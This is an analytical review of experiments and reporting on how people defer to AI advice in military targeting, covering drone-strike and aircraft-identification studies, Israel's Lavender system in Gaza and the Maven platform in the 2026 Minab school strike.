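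After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with a human adviser changed their answer. The median answer for the whole group rose one step along the scale, from sacrificing most of the soldiers to a balanced sacrifice, still well short of what the adviser recommended. After the second recommendation, 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again, and 16 of the 30 returned to their original answer. About a third of all the cadets finished more protective of civilians than they began.

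The robot and the human adviser appeared about equally persuasive, at 49% and 48%, but the groups were so small that the true difference could be up to about 25 percentage points in either direction.

The cadets wrote differently about the two kinds of adviser. Those with a robot often questioned whether it could have a moral opinion. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote, and another called it "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". Cadets with a human adviser sometimes thought little of the advice, and one called his adviser an idiot, but none doubted that a person was capable of moral reasoning. Despite their doubts, the cadets with a robot were, as a group, no less likely to change their minds. Few cadets in either group said they were just following the adviser, and most gave the number of lives saved or the innocence of civilians as their reason.

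Tossell and colleagues call the return to the first answer a "moral rebound". Its cause is hard to know because the civilian-protecting advice always came second and no group answered three times without advice. The cadets may have been following the adviser again, returning to their own view, or having second thoughts that any repeated question would have prompted. There is some support for the first explanation in Wolff's dissertation at the University of Regensburg, which tested advice on nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people for others. Advice to respect a moral rule reliably changed people's choices, whether it came from an AI or a person, while advice to maximise the good had little effect. Cadets may therefore have followed the second recommendation partly because people find that kind of advice easier to accept.

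### Advice about facts and advice about values

The two studies' numbers are closer than their main findings suggest, which seem to point to heavy deference in one and influence that wears off in the other. About half the cadets changed their choice after one recommendation, and some of the others had already chosen what the robot recommended, so they could not shift towards it. The clearer difference is that only the cadets later received a competing recommendation, so nobody knows whether Holbrook's participants would have switched back as easily.

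The two tasks also involved different kinds of question. The drone task had a correct answer that participants had seen briefly and partly forgotten, and the robot claimed image-processing skills that would settle it. The cadets had all the facts and had to decide how to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians', where a machine has no obvious advantage. Christen and colleagues found the same split within a single experiment, in which people had to decide where to bring down a terrorist's drone with help from an AI or a human expert. Participants rated the AI higher than the human on expertise but lower on moral responsibility.

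The distinction between factual and moral advice is harder to maintain in practice, because a targeting system's factual output often decides the moral question. An officer who would never let a computer determine how many civilian deaths a target justifies may still accept its estimate of how many civilians are in the building.

The advice also differed in form. Holbrook's robot gave only a verdict, so participants could accept it only on trust. The cadets' advisers named an aim, either saving the most lives or sparing civilians, and a cadet could agree with that aim without respecting the adviser. This may be why so many cadets followed a robot whose morals they doubted.

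However, explanations do not reliably protect people from bad advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants new to AI who received a written explanation switched to the AI's answer in 76.7% of cases when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. Experienced users were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, switching in 51.1% and 36.9% of cases.

The remaining possible explanation is military training, since Holbrook's participants were civilians and Tossell's were cadets with some teaching in ethics. The Australian shoot-or-don't-shoot simulations help test this because they gave military participants a question of fact. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops, some with labels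 like those produced by image-recognition software. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to whether the cadets correctly decided to shoot or hold fire. In one series of films, the cadets did much worse when the stranger held a camera instead of a rifle, and correct labels did not measurably help them.

Dobos and colleagues offer two explanations. They had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, and the cadets could see the scene for themselves. The warning cannot fully explain the result, since Holbrook's robot also called itself fallible and people followed it anyway. The clear view is a more convincing explanation because Holbrook's participants had to rely on memory, but the labels had no significant effect in the lower-resolution films either. Holbrook's robot also contradicted people after they had answered and then asked them to choose again,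 whereas the labels were only displayed on the screen.

It is too early to credit the training. Neither Holbrook's experiments nor Tossell's compared civilians with cadets on the same task, and *What is Human in Judgment?* compared the two groups on identifying aircraft. Moral choices also shift with the setting. In *Trolley dilemma in the sky* (Christen, Narvaez and colleagues, 2021), Air Force cadets and civilian students were less willing to sacrifice one person to save five when that person had a higher social value, especially if the mission was military.

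### What a simulation can show about combat

Because the researchers controlled the machine's advice, the drone experiments are good evidence that such advice alone can cause people to abandon a correct judgment about whom to kill. The effect does not seem to depend much on social pressure from a talking robot, since the text box produced it too. Interviews afterwards indicated that participants took the task seriously, so indifference is an unlikely explanation.

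The 58% and 67% rates are not reliable estimates of how often drone crews would defer. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to real methods of identifying targets and was not very stressful, and that future studies should use trained people. A real crew might keep watching the building, ask for another sensor or consult an analyst. It would also know something about how its software had performed before, and would have to live with the deaths and answer for them. Some of these differences should reduce deference, but fear and overload could increase it. Holbrook and colleagues suspect that demanding situations make people readier to treat a machine as a teammate and trust it, but their experiments did not test this.

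The setting of the cadets' exercise was more realistic than its dilemma. Working with the same assistant for three months resembles military work far more than completing twelve trials with an unfamiliar one. But the cadets could choose between four and six million deaths on a questionnaire, and change their answer twice, without consequences, whereas an officer who has already ordered a strike cannot go back to an earlier choice.

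Improvements in AI have not made the 2024 result out of date, because the robot followed a script and the experiment measured people's responses to it. Later work has mainly added military participants, human advisers for comparison and more frightening scenes. UC Merced describes one virtual-reality study with smoke, heat and the smell of burning, in which more than half the participants delayed leaving because a robot told them to stay. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) review the field in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* and conclude that trust in AI concerns both its performance and its morality, and varies with the system, the person and the context. On that view, the best evidence about a particular targeting system would come from testing its own operators with errors planted among its real outputs.

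## Aircraft identification tests with civilians in nine countries and West Point cadets

Two related studies asked civilians and future army officers to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, using advice that was often wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries and found that people with some knowledge of AI followed its advice more readily than people with almost none. For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as civilians of similar age and education, though their training probably doesn't explain the difference. The finding that both groups often rejected correct advice depends heavily on the counting method.

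### One trial from start to finish

Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They could identify it by the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail. They first completed five practice rounds with a clear view, no time limit and immediate feedback. Ten test rounds followed, five easier and then five harder, with 7 or 10 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft covered. A careful participant could still work out the right answer in the easier rounds, but in the harder ones, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

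In an easier round, for example, a cadet compares the wings and tail with the guide and answers that the aircraft is friendly. On the next screen, he reads that an AI algorithm has identified the aircraft as an enemy and that the algorithm has "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions. The screen also shows his first answer, and he then gives a final one. If the aircraft is friendly and he changes his answer to "enemy", the researchers count this commission error as automation bias. If the aircraft is an enemy and he stays with "friendly", they count it as algorithm aversion.

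The adviser was an AI in some rounds and a human analyst in others, and the text sometimes described it as still in testing. In about one round in nine, participants read that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood. The researchers decided at random whether the advice would be right, so a "well tested" adviser was right no more often than one still in training. As with the robot in Holbrook's drone experiments, participants had no good reason to trust the advice.

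### The knowledge curve

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 people in each country in 2022. The samples were representative of all adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea, and of urban adults in China and Russia. Each participant's score for AI background combined knowledge (two quiz questions), familiarity (how much they had heard about AI or worked with it) and experience (programming, and using applications that they recognised as AI). Only 25 people got both quiz questions fully right.

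The researchers expected a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. People who know nothing about AI may be wary of it, while those who know a little may feel sure that it works without knowing where it fails. The results roughly matched this prediction. The table shows the estimated probability that a participant changed an answer after receiving AI advice.

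| Measure of AI background | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

These figures count every change of answer after AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they measure reliance in general and not automation bias. Participants who did badly in practice provide better evidence that knowledge helps. In this group, only about half of the switches that changed the outcome were from a wrong answer to a right one among people with little AI background, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most.

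The evidence is also weaker for the right-hand end of the curve than for the left. In the statistical model behind the combined figures, a background score of *b* changes the log-odds of switching by 1.289*b* − 1.547*b*². If people with no background switch 20% of the time, the rate peaks at about 25% at *b* = 0.42 and falls to 16% at *b* = 1. But the highest score in the sample was 0.86, where the formula gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background, so the rest of the drop is an extrapolation. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, so the falling side of the curve rests on far fewer people than the rising side. The raw averages support some decline among better-informed people, but they peak near the mean score of 0.23 rather than at 0.42.

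Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes a later study in which ChatGPT users generally overestimated how well they had done, and those who considered themselves more AI-literate tended to be more overconfident. This suggests that people can know a good deal about AI and still misjudge how much it has helped them. The study does not refute the curve, because it measured how people judged their own performance, not how readily they accept advice.

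### Fewer commission errors among cadets

The West Point survey took place in May 2025. The course director of a compulsory introduction to international relations emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey in return for a very small course bonus. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The measure of bias included only the easier rounds with AI advice, because in those rounds participants could have checked the advice against the picture. Jovchevski and colleagues set a similar condition for calling an error automation bias. Civilians switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of these rounds and cadets in 3.9%.

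A regression in the same paper gives rates about twice as high, 18.2% for civilians and 8.3% for cadets, because it includes only trials with wrong advice. The first pair of figures divides by all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. The regression also adjusts for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. If the advice was wrong in half of the trials, doubling the first pair of figures gives nearly the same rates as the regression.

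| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated trials with wrong advice (half of the total) | 796 | 258 |
| Wrong advice followed, as a share of wrong-advice trials | 18% | 8% |
| Right advice "rejected", as a share of right-advice trials | 90% | 89% |

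The higher rates are the useful ones for judging how risky a wrong recommendation is. A commander could expect about one cadet in twelve, not one in twenty-five, to follow the software when it errs, at least on this task. The cadets' rate is imprecise because it rests on only 20 errors, but the top of its 95% confidence interval (4.4% to 12.1%) is still below the bottom of the civilians' interval (15.0%).

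### How much right advice people really rejected

The last row of the table shows people rejecting about nine out of ten correct recommendations, but much of that figure probably comes from people who already agreed with the AI. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and 44% of all rounds had AI advice, which makes about 519 trials, close to the paper's total of 516. The civilian total matches in the same way, so both seem to include every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the participant and the AI gave the same answer. A cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft, read that the AI agreed and kept his answer would then count as having rejected correct advice, because the paper defines following advice as switching to it.

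A fairer measure would include only trials in which the first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right. Practice scores give a rough estimate of how often first answers were wrong. Cadets were right in 77% of practice rounds. If they did equally well in the easier test rounds, about 59 of their 258 trials with correct advice began with a wrong answer. They switched in 29 of those, so they rejected the correction about half the time. If only 65% of their first answers were right, the rejection rate rises to 68%.

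For civilians, the rejection rate would be about 80% if their first answers were right 52% of the time, as in practice, and 72% if they were right 65% of the time. Whether cadets were also better than civilians at accepting corrections therefore depends on how accurate each group was before receiving advice. The paper's nearly identical figures of 45.1% and 44.4% are not enough to tell, because a group that starts with more right answers has fewer wrong answers to correct.

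The claim that people reject right advice more often than they follow wrong advice still holds after the recount. On these estimates, it would fail only if first answers had been right about 88% of the time, well above either group's practice score. But people treated advice from human analysts in almost the same way, so the result doesn't show that they objected to the machine in particular, as the term *algorithm aversion* implies. Cadets changed 6.5% of their answers on AI advice and 6.1% on human advice, while the matched civilians changed 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin acknowledge that people may keep an answer simply because they are confident in it.

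Both groups also switched to the AI's answer much less often than participants in the drone experiments. Random advice contradicts half of all first answers, however good those answers are, so cadets faced about 258 disagreements with the AI and civilians about 796. Cadets switched in roughly 19% of them and civilians in 28%, compared with 58% and 67% in Holbrook's two experiments. Skill cannot explain the difference, since the civilians' practice scores were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Holbrook's participants may have switched more because they had to rely on their memory of a brief view and their robot claimed to have the relevant skill, whereas the aircraft participants had longer to look and received their advice as a line or two of text. The aircraft participants also had less reason to agonise over their answers, because these did not lead to a missile strike.

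### Cadets and the "well tested" label

Cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when the text described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6% when it described the adviser as still in testing. Matched civilians changed almost the same share under both descriptions (11.7% and 11.4%). The ratio between the cadets' two figures is more reliable than the figures themselves, because the overall switching rates in the paper's summary tables are about twice as high, without explanation (14% for cadets and 23% for civilians).

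Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin interpret this as a sign of calibrated trust, and outside the laboratory it would often be sensible to rely more on a tested system than on an untested one. In the experiment, however, the tested adviser was no more accurate than the untested one. The cadets were responding to a claim about accuracy, and such a claim is useful only to the extent that it is true. If the army thoroughly tests an aircraft classifier in the desert and then sends it to a snowy front, an officer who trusts it because of its test record is following a sensible habit but may still make more mistakes than a colleague who ignores the record.

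*Too Sure for Our Own Good* reports that when such signals were unreliable, participants were more likely to accept an AI's recommendation if it came with high confidence, even if it was wrong, and to reject an accurate one if it came with misleadingly low confidence. Those confidence scores were attached to the recommendations themselves, whereas the cadets read a general description of the adviser's testing. In both cases, whoever supplies the label, such as a manufacturer with a product to sell, has a lot of influence.

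The description also affected the wider public in the 2022 study, but its effect depended on what people already thought of AI. Those who trusted AI more than average switched substantially more often when the algorithm was described as well tested. For those who trusted it less, their general opinion of AI mattered more than the information about testing. An accurate test report may therefore do little to persuade an operator who already distrusts AI.

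### Whether training made the difference

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* presented the result as evidence that training works, but the paper says the cause of the gap is beyond its scope. The paper supports training as a possible explanation by noting that all cadets learn about military technology and combat decision-making, that West Point teaches them all about AI, and that the academy's 2024–25 theme was "The Human and the Machine". Cadets scored nearly twice as high as the civilians on AI knowledge.

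Cadets changed their answers about 45% less often than civilians, whether the advice came from an AI or a person. If lessons about AI were the main reason, the difference would probably appear mostly with AI advice. AI background was also not a significant predictor of bias in the regression. The cause therefore seems to be more general than knowledge of AI. It could still be military training, which may teach people to stand by their own observations, but it could equally be skill at the task.

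The cadets were much better at identifying aircraft, and people who can identify an aircraft themselves need advice less. In Horowitz and Kahn's larger sample, participants with no correct practice answers switched more than 25% of the time on AI advice, while those with a perfect score switched only 18% of the time. The gap between cadets and civilians remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only crudely. Someone who can identify three aircraft in four would still get three or fewer out of five right 37% of the time. Adjusting for such a noisy score removes only part of the effect of skill, and the rest may appear in the results as an effect of being at West Point.

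The two surveys were also three years apart. The paper argues that this does not matter because the aircraft task does not depend on technology. That is true of the pictures, but people's opinion of the adviser does depend on technology. Between 2022 and 2025, millions of people used chatbots and saw them both make mistakes and improve, so it is hard to know whether the delay made the cadets look more or less cautious. Testing a group of civilian students in 2025 would have been an easy way to settle this.

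Nationality could also matter, because the cadets attended an American academy, the civilians came from nine countries, and the regression does not adjust for country. It does adjust for gender, as men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the civilians. The cadets were volunteers from one course, but the course is compulsory, so they came from every field of study. More than half of those who received the invitation did not finish the survey, and those who did may have been more conscientious or more interested in the subject.

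Attitudes are another possible explanation. Civilians who agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed. This could make cadets more likely to check the AI's answers. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), the annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, people who viewed AI favourably corrected fewer of its mistakes. But cadets were more likely than civilians to find AI exciting and useful, and their overall trust score was slightly higher. That score did not predict bias in the regression. If attitudes mattered, it was probably cadets' doubt about AI's accuracy that did, which the overall score combines with other attitudes.

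A convincing test of training would randomly assign some cadets to it and compare them with classmates who had not yet had it. Without such a test, the study supports only the narrower conclusion that unusually well-prepared future officers resisted wrong advice better than young civilians did. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", but he also thought the results suggested that training could be effective.

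Even a perfect comparison of this kind would miss some errors that matter in an operations room. Participants could not revise their answers when no advice came, so the researchers could not measure omission errors. Complacency also had little chance to develop, because there were only ten rounds and the advice was wrong in about half of them. Each cadet answered alone, with no standing order on how much to trust the adviser. The researchers point out that an army's procedures can cause over-reliance even if its personnel are not biased, as the Patriot crews' training did.

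### Military personnel and strike approval

The cadets had not yet served as officers, but *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, tested a larger group of military personnel on a decision closer to combat. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a detailed replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky (2026), who co-wrote the study, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The preference was strongest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He and his colleagues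 found no evidence of automation bias.

This is the best available evidence against assuming that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. It also differs from the aircraft tests, in which the source of the advice hardly mattered. High stakes may be the reason, since the Israeli participants had to consider civilian deaths, while misidentifying an aircraft harmed nobody, even in the test's fictional scenario. Holbrook's participants were similarly more reluctant to change their answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian".

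But people can trust a machine less than a person and still trust it too much. Suppose that soldiers approve 80% of strikes recommended by analysts and 70% of those recommended by software, and that only half of the software's recommendations are sound. They would clearly prefer human advice and still approve far too many of the software's targets. For the same reason, closing the gap by providing more information is an improvement only if the information helped people distinguish sound recommendations from unsound ones. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations and calls for research on the conditions that make people rely on AI more or less.

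## Lavender and the approval of AI-listed targets in Gaza

*Black Box Warfare* found no sign of automation bias among Israeli personnel using a replica of a targeting system. Yet one Israeli officer has described taking about 20 seconds to approve each person for bombing after a program called Lavender had marked them as a suspected militant. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account of how they choose targets. Most of the testimony from this officer and others, if accurate, describes an army that told reviewers to accept the software's output, rather than reviewers who trusted it too much of their own accord.

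### How the software produces a list

Lavender rates people, while another system, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), looks for buildings and other structures. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an article in the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine, revealed the system of that name using the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender analyses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and scores almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. The army sets a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.

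For *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, published in The Washington Post, Dwoskin (2024) interviewed more than a dozen people and listed some factors that raise a person's score, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phone number or address. A man who has moved twice, replaced his phone and shares a family chat group with a militant cousin could therefore score highly without ever having fought.

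*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026) identifies the method as positive-unlabeled learning. The software starts with a few confirmed militants and a large unlabelled population, and scores everyone by their resemblance to the confirmed cases. How well that resemblance predicts whether someone is a militant depends on who the confirmed cases were. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, although they made up most of the list. Another source said that the training data included civil defence workers, which would make the software more likely to mark civilians.

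Gospel uses hundreds of algorithms to search intercepted messages, satellite images and other data for tunnels, rockets and similar targets. An analyst vets each recommendation, and if it passes, a senior officer adds it to the army's "target bank". According to a former chief of staff quoted by the Post, analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and the machine produced 100 a day. A third program, Where's Daddy?, reportedly tracked the people on Lavender's list and alerted officers when a target entered the family home, so that the air force could bomb the target there.

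### The officers' account and the army's denial

For the first two weeks of the war, Abraham's sources said, Lavender was only an auxiliary tool. Intelligence staff then checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets by hand and found that it was right about 90% of the time, after which the army approved Lavender's lists for general use. Officers no longer had to look at the raw intelligence or ask why the software had marked someone, and their superiors in effect asked them to treat its output as an order. For junior militants, the only remaining identity check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. B., who described himself as "a stamp of approval", said he spent 20 seconds on each of these checks and did dozens a day.

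Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people, but the 20-second figure came from one officer, B., describing his own work. +972 Magazine later attributed it to "intelligence officers".

The Post's investigation describes slower and less uniform checking. Vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but the army reduced this to one when the war began. One soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without any corroboration, and another person said that at times the only requirement was that the target was male. The Post's reporting therefore supports the claim that there was sometimes almost no checking, but not that this was always the case.

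The IDF told +972 that such tools only assist officers and that an analyst must independently verify every target. It told The Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, as quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). In JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’* (September 2026), a military source said that AI can never be the sole basis for identifying a target, and that every strike goes through intelligence work, planning, legal review, a commander's approval and a reassessment in real time.

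The two sides disagree more about how people used the software's output than about the software itself. A database of scores works as a target list if officers only have to confirm that the person is a man, but as a research aid if they have to build a case from other evidence. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully check the reports without access to the IDF's systems, but still judges that the IDF used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

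### The cost of checking the list

If 10% of the 37,000 were errors, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people. The table below shows how long reviewing the whole list would take, depending on the time an officer spends on each name. The last column divides the work among 300 people, roughly the number of soldiers who, according to the Post, staffed the army's target centre around the clock early in the war.

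| Time per person | Total for 37,000 people | Work for each of 300 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 41 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | 6 hours |
| 5 minutes | 3,080 hours | 10 hours |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | 123 hours |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | 617 hours |

The army could not have spent five hours investigating each person on the list within weeks, because that would have taken each soldier about 77 eight-hour shifts. But a five-minute check of everyone would have taken each soldier little more than one long shift, so the length of the list does not explain why a check would last only 20 seconds. At that rate, B. would have spent just 20 minutes a day on checks, even with 60 names to review.

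If a five-minute review had found half of the 3,700 errors, the extra 2,880 hours of work would have taken 1,850 people off the list, which is about an hour and a half of an officer's time for each person. If the review had found only one error in ten, each removal would have taken about eight hours. How many errors a five-minute review would have found is unknown, and depends on whether the files contained anything that contradicted the score.

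The calculation assumes that one officer reviewed each person once and that all 300 soldiers were free to do it, but some of them had other work, including Gospel's targets. It also combines figures from different times. The 37,000 was a peak, and the total changed whenever the army moved the threshold. The army did not necessarily strike everyone on the list, so the figures do not show that it killed 3,700 people by mistake.

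The 10% error rate is also uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 13%, or 2,400 to 5,000 people. Abraham also describes the sample as a test of affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere treats the 10% as people outside its military wing. A policeman employed by the Hamas government would be a correct result under the first definition and an error under the second.

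The rate may also have risen after the army took the sample. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that people in a devastated territory change phones and move repeatedly to survive. As more civilians did so, these signs would have become less reliable for identifying militants. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

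### Thresholds and permitted deaths

B. said that superiors constantly pressed his unit for more targets, and that the unit used a lower threshold for attacks on days when too few people scored highly enough. The software then began to list police officers and civil defence workers.

Small changes in the threshold can matter a great deal because most people in Gaza are not militants. On the reported figures, Lavender wrongly marked about one in 600 non-militant residents. If a lower threshold had doubled that rate, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 7,400 people. The 90% result applied only to the threshold staff had used for the sample, so an officer who lowered the threshold could no longer rely on that result.

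Rules on civilian casualties could have caused many more deaths than wrong identifications. Two of Abraham's sources said that early in the war the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. With a limit of 15, ten strikes could kill 150 bystanders within the rules, while a 10% error rate would add one wrongly identified target. Even if Lavender had made no mistakes, the rules would still have allowed those 150 deaths. These casualty figures are upper limits, not averages. The IDF denies that it had automatic casualty thresholds, according to JNS's *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians*.

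Officers also used software to estimate how many civilians were present. One soldier told the Post that his unit estimated the number of people from the phones connecting to a nearby tower, then divided it by the district's usual population. A building with an occupancy of 25% or less got a green light and went to a commander for a decision. Suppose a district normally has 1,000 residents and the phones suggest that 240 remain. If half of the people still there are children without phones or adults with dead batteries, the real number is 480, or 48% of the usual population, but the software still gives a green light.

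Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch told +972 Magazine that the army's use of these systems came down to "human decisions". Ben Daniel (2026) attributes more to the software in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*. He cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war, at which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had hit 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. About a month later, the army announced that it had attacked 15,000. Ben Daniel argues that AI closed this gap and made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, lawful decisions.

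His second point is stronger. Air forces destroyed cities long before AI existed, and according to the same account, Netanyahu said he did not care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. But software that supplies names and addresses is much more useful to an army that wants a separate justification for each of thousands of strikes.

Defenders of the systems say they save lives. The IDF told the Post that its tools had reduced collateral damage and made a human-led process more accurate. B. himself trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may have been right, but showing this would require knowing how often analysts made errors when working without Lavender under the same pressure.

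### Individual bias or ordered reliance

A reviewer shows automation bias when he fails to act on contrary evidence within his reach. Under ordered reliance, his superiors tell him to accept the software's output or limit him to a check that cannot find most of the errors. A man's voice on the phone does not show whether he is a civilian, so an alert, sceptical officer who checked only that targets were male would have approved the same wrongly marked men as a careless one.

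Under such an order, an officer can correctly believe that one name in ten is wrong and still approve all ten. One source described a protocol of this kind, in which officers went ahead without being sure about a particular person because the results were statistically acceptable. Another defended spending intelligence officers' time on verification only for senior commanders. Officers who followed that rule would check a senior name carefully and let a junior one through, even if both came from the same software. The difference would reflect how much the army valued avoiding each kind of mistake rather than how much the officers trusted the software.

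There are also signs of bias. B. said that officers checked Lavender's work at first, but checked only the target's sex once they saw that the system was usually right. This resembles the complacency psychologists find in individual operators, except that here it became a protocol. The soldiers in the Post's account who attacked without any corroboration are more likely examples of individual bias, at least if the one-source rule still applied to them. The Post also reports that an analyst could double-click to see the information behind a prediction, so some contrary evidence may have been easy to reach. But poor training and haste could also explain the soldiers' behaviour.

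The two explanations can overlap. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes Lavender's operators as having the option, rather than an order, to defer to it. If the army only permitted officers to skip the checks, each officer's trust in the software would have determined how often he did so.

According to the Post, the intelligence reports that senior commanders received typically did not indicate whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. Commanders who did not know they were relying on a machine could hardly over-trust it, but they also had no reason to question its recommendations more closely. This weakens the IDF's argument that later stages of approval would correct a wrong identification.

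### Evidence that could separate them

The most direct evidence would be the instructions that reviewers received in October 2023. The software's logs would be nearly as useful if they recorded how long officers spent on each name and which files they opened. A sudden drop in review times across all units on the day the army approved Lavender's lists would point to an order, while a gradual decline that varied between officers would look more like complacency.

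Records of rejected names would help too, especially if they showed whether superiors overruled or punished the officers who rejected them. Investigators could also compare how the same officers handled names from human informants. If they approved those names just as quickly, the cause was probably haste or policy rather than trust in a machine. In a more controlled test, investigators would give officers enough time and a clear duty to check, then plant the names of known civilians in the list. Officers who still approved those names without opening the files would be showing automation bias.

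Reporting since 2024 has produced more testimony but no such records. In 2025 Gizmodo still relied on +972 and the Post for its account of Where's Daddy? and of the commander who had championed AI in Israeli intelligence. The largest addition was the September 2026 documentary *NAZA*, named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Its directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, and say the film is about orders and policies, not deviations from them.

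That favours ordered reliance, but the film is not fully independent of the earlier reports. Abraham wrote the 2024 investigation, and he and Szor had already published some of the soldiers' testimony as news articles. The Times of Israel's *IDF rejects testimonies in Israeli-made documentary about AI-powered killing in Gaza* reports the IDF's objection that nobody can verify the anonymous speakers' identities. The IDF also says that intelligence personnel usually see only the first stages of targeting. This second objection somewhat weakens the speakers' claims about how commanders weighed civilian deaths, but it matters less for their account of how officers checked Lavender's names, because they saw that stage.

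## Maven and the strike on the Minab school in 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US military records still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. It was one of more than 1,000 targets that staff processed with the help of a platform called the Maven Smart System. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to warn them about outdated intelligence, but the company that makes it says this was not its responsibility. The officers in Gaza described accepting what their software produced, whereas some of the American staff may have been reassured by the absence of a warning.

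### What Maven does

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that trained image-recognition algorithms on footage from drones and other sensors. The Maven Smart System platform combines the algorithms' output with other intelligence. Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn* that Google was the programme's first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests over its role, and that Palantir Technologies replaced it.

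The platform draws on more than 150 data inputs, including satellite imagery, drone feeds, radar and intercepted signals. According to Military Times, it classifies targets, recommends weapons and puts together strike plans. An officer can plan a strike by clicking and dragging in a single program, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes.

The image recognition finds objects, such as vehicles, but someone still has to decide what they mean. Shabibi describes a case from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor said he was a farm worker whose friends were driving him home from an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim, but if he was telling the truth, people mistook a vehicle that Maven had correctly detected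 for a threat.

According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old and have little bearing on Minab, where the problem was an outdated label on a building.

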